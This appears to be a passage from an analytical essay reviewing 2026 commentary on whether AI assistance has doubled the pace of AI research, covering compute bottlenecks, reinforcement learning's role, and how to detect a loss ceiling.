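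Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's records show its researchers using about ten times as many tokens as in July and writing far more code. As in Naam's figures, however, they run few extra experiments. Grendel1209 argues that if AI assistance really doubles the speed of research at Anthropic, it should also have a large effect at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind. But the two companies may use AI differently.

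### What a doubling says about the feedback loop

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's findings. He considers it clear that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought. Whether progress will then keep accelerating on fixed hardware is less clear, and he examines the links in the feedback loop one at a time:

- Better models supply more research labour. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour.
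- More labour has to produce more research even when computation doesn't grow faster. The doubling suggests that it does, and Davidson thinks it rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. A bottleneck could still appear later.
- More research has to produce better models. Davidson raises his estimate of this only a little, because he attributes most of the acceleration to extra labour.

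Under the bottleneck formula from the growth models, a doubling in the pace of research would rule out only strong bottlenecks. With computation for experiments held fixed, ρ = −1 caps the speed-up at 2, so a speed-up above 2 would rule out that value and anything lower. But with ρ = −0.4, doubling the pace would take 5.2 times as much research labour, compared with 4 times if there were no bottleneck. Nobody can measure research labour precisely enough to tell these apart, and the difference becomes large only at much higher speed-ups.

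Davidson also points out that progress accelerated whether or not AI was responsible. If extra labour wasn't the reason, research must have become more productive, which also strengthens the loop. This doesn't always follow, because a single discovery can speed up progress for a while without making the next one any easier.

### Reinforcement learning arriving late

Reinforcement learning may have been such a discovery. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the LessWrong user nostalgebraist responded to METR by looking at each company's progress separately. The industry's pace nearly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and only OpenAI sped up then. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, which let it catch up and take the lead. If AI assistance had come on top of reinforcement learning, the industry as a whole would have doubled its pace twice, but it did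 not. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't be the same one OpenAI had a year earlier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three of four measures of capability, reasoning models brought a one-time jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused these changes. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

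METR also found that the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, as one would expect if Anthropic was partly catching up. METR suggests two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The Claude scores count against the simplest version of nostalgebraist's account. Between June 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic's Sonnet models gained 10 points with almost no change in loss, a rate of 15 points a year. dprkay puts Anthropic's recent trend, after its pace doubled, at 27 to 29 points a year, so the earlier pace was also about 15. So improvements outside pretraining were already large enough to account for Anthropic's entire earlier rate of progress. Reinforcement learning could still explain the doubling, but only if Anthropic greatly expanded it in late 2025.

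The two explanations lead to different forecasts. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already takes up too much of companies' training computation for its share to double again. If the acceleration came from raising that share, progress may soon depend on hardware growth again, whereas acceleration from AI assistance has no such obvious limit.

### Looking for a complexity ceiling

AI progress has sped up so far. If hard problems were holding research back, progress would eventually slow. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. METR's evidence mostly covers tasks with clear answers, where reinforcement learning works best.

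Even so, each improvement may be taking more effort. A tenfold increase in OpenAI's token use has not produced a tenfold increase in the speed of progress. Possible reasons include that the problems are hard, that agents duplicate each other's work, that they wait for experiments to finish, and that researchers use tokens carelessly because they are cheap. At the same time, the companies were hiring, buying chips and improving their data. No company has published a full-scale version of Patel and Han's experiment, which would separate the effects of data from those of model design.

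Loss will eventually level off, and outsiders may then find it hard to say why. The text that models still fail to predict could be truly random, predicting it could take too much computation, or the company could have moved its chips to reinforcement learning. A shared test would help narrow down the cause, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one for all the leading companies. If models with different designs and very different budgets all stopped at the same loss, the cause would more likely lie in the text than in any one company's methods. If a bigger budget still lowered the loss, the models would not yet have reached the lowest loss possible.
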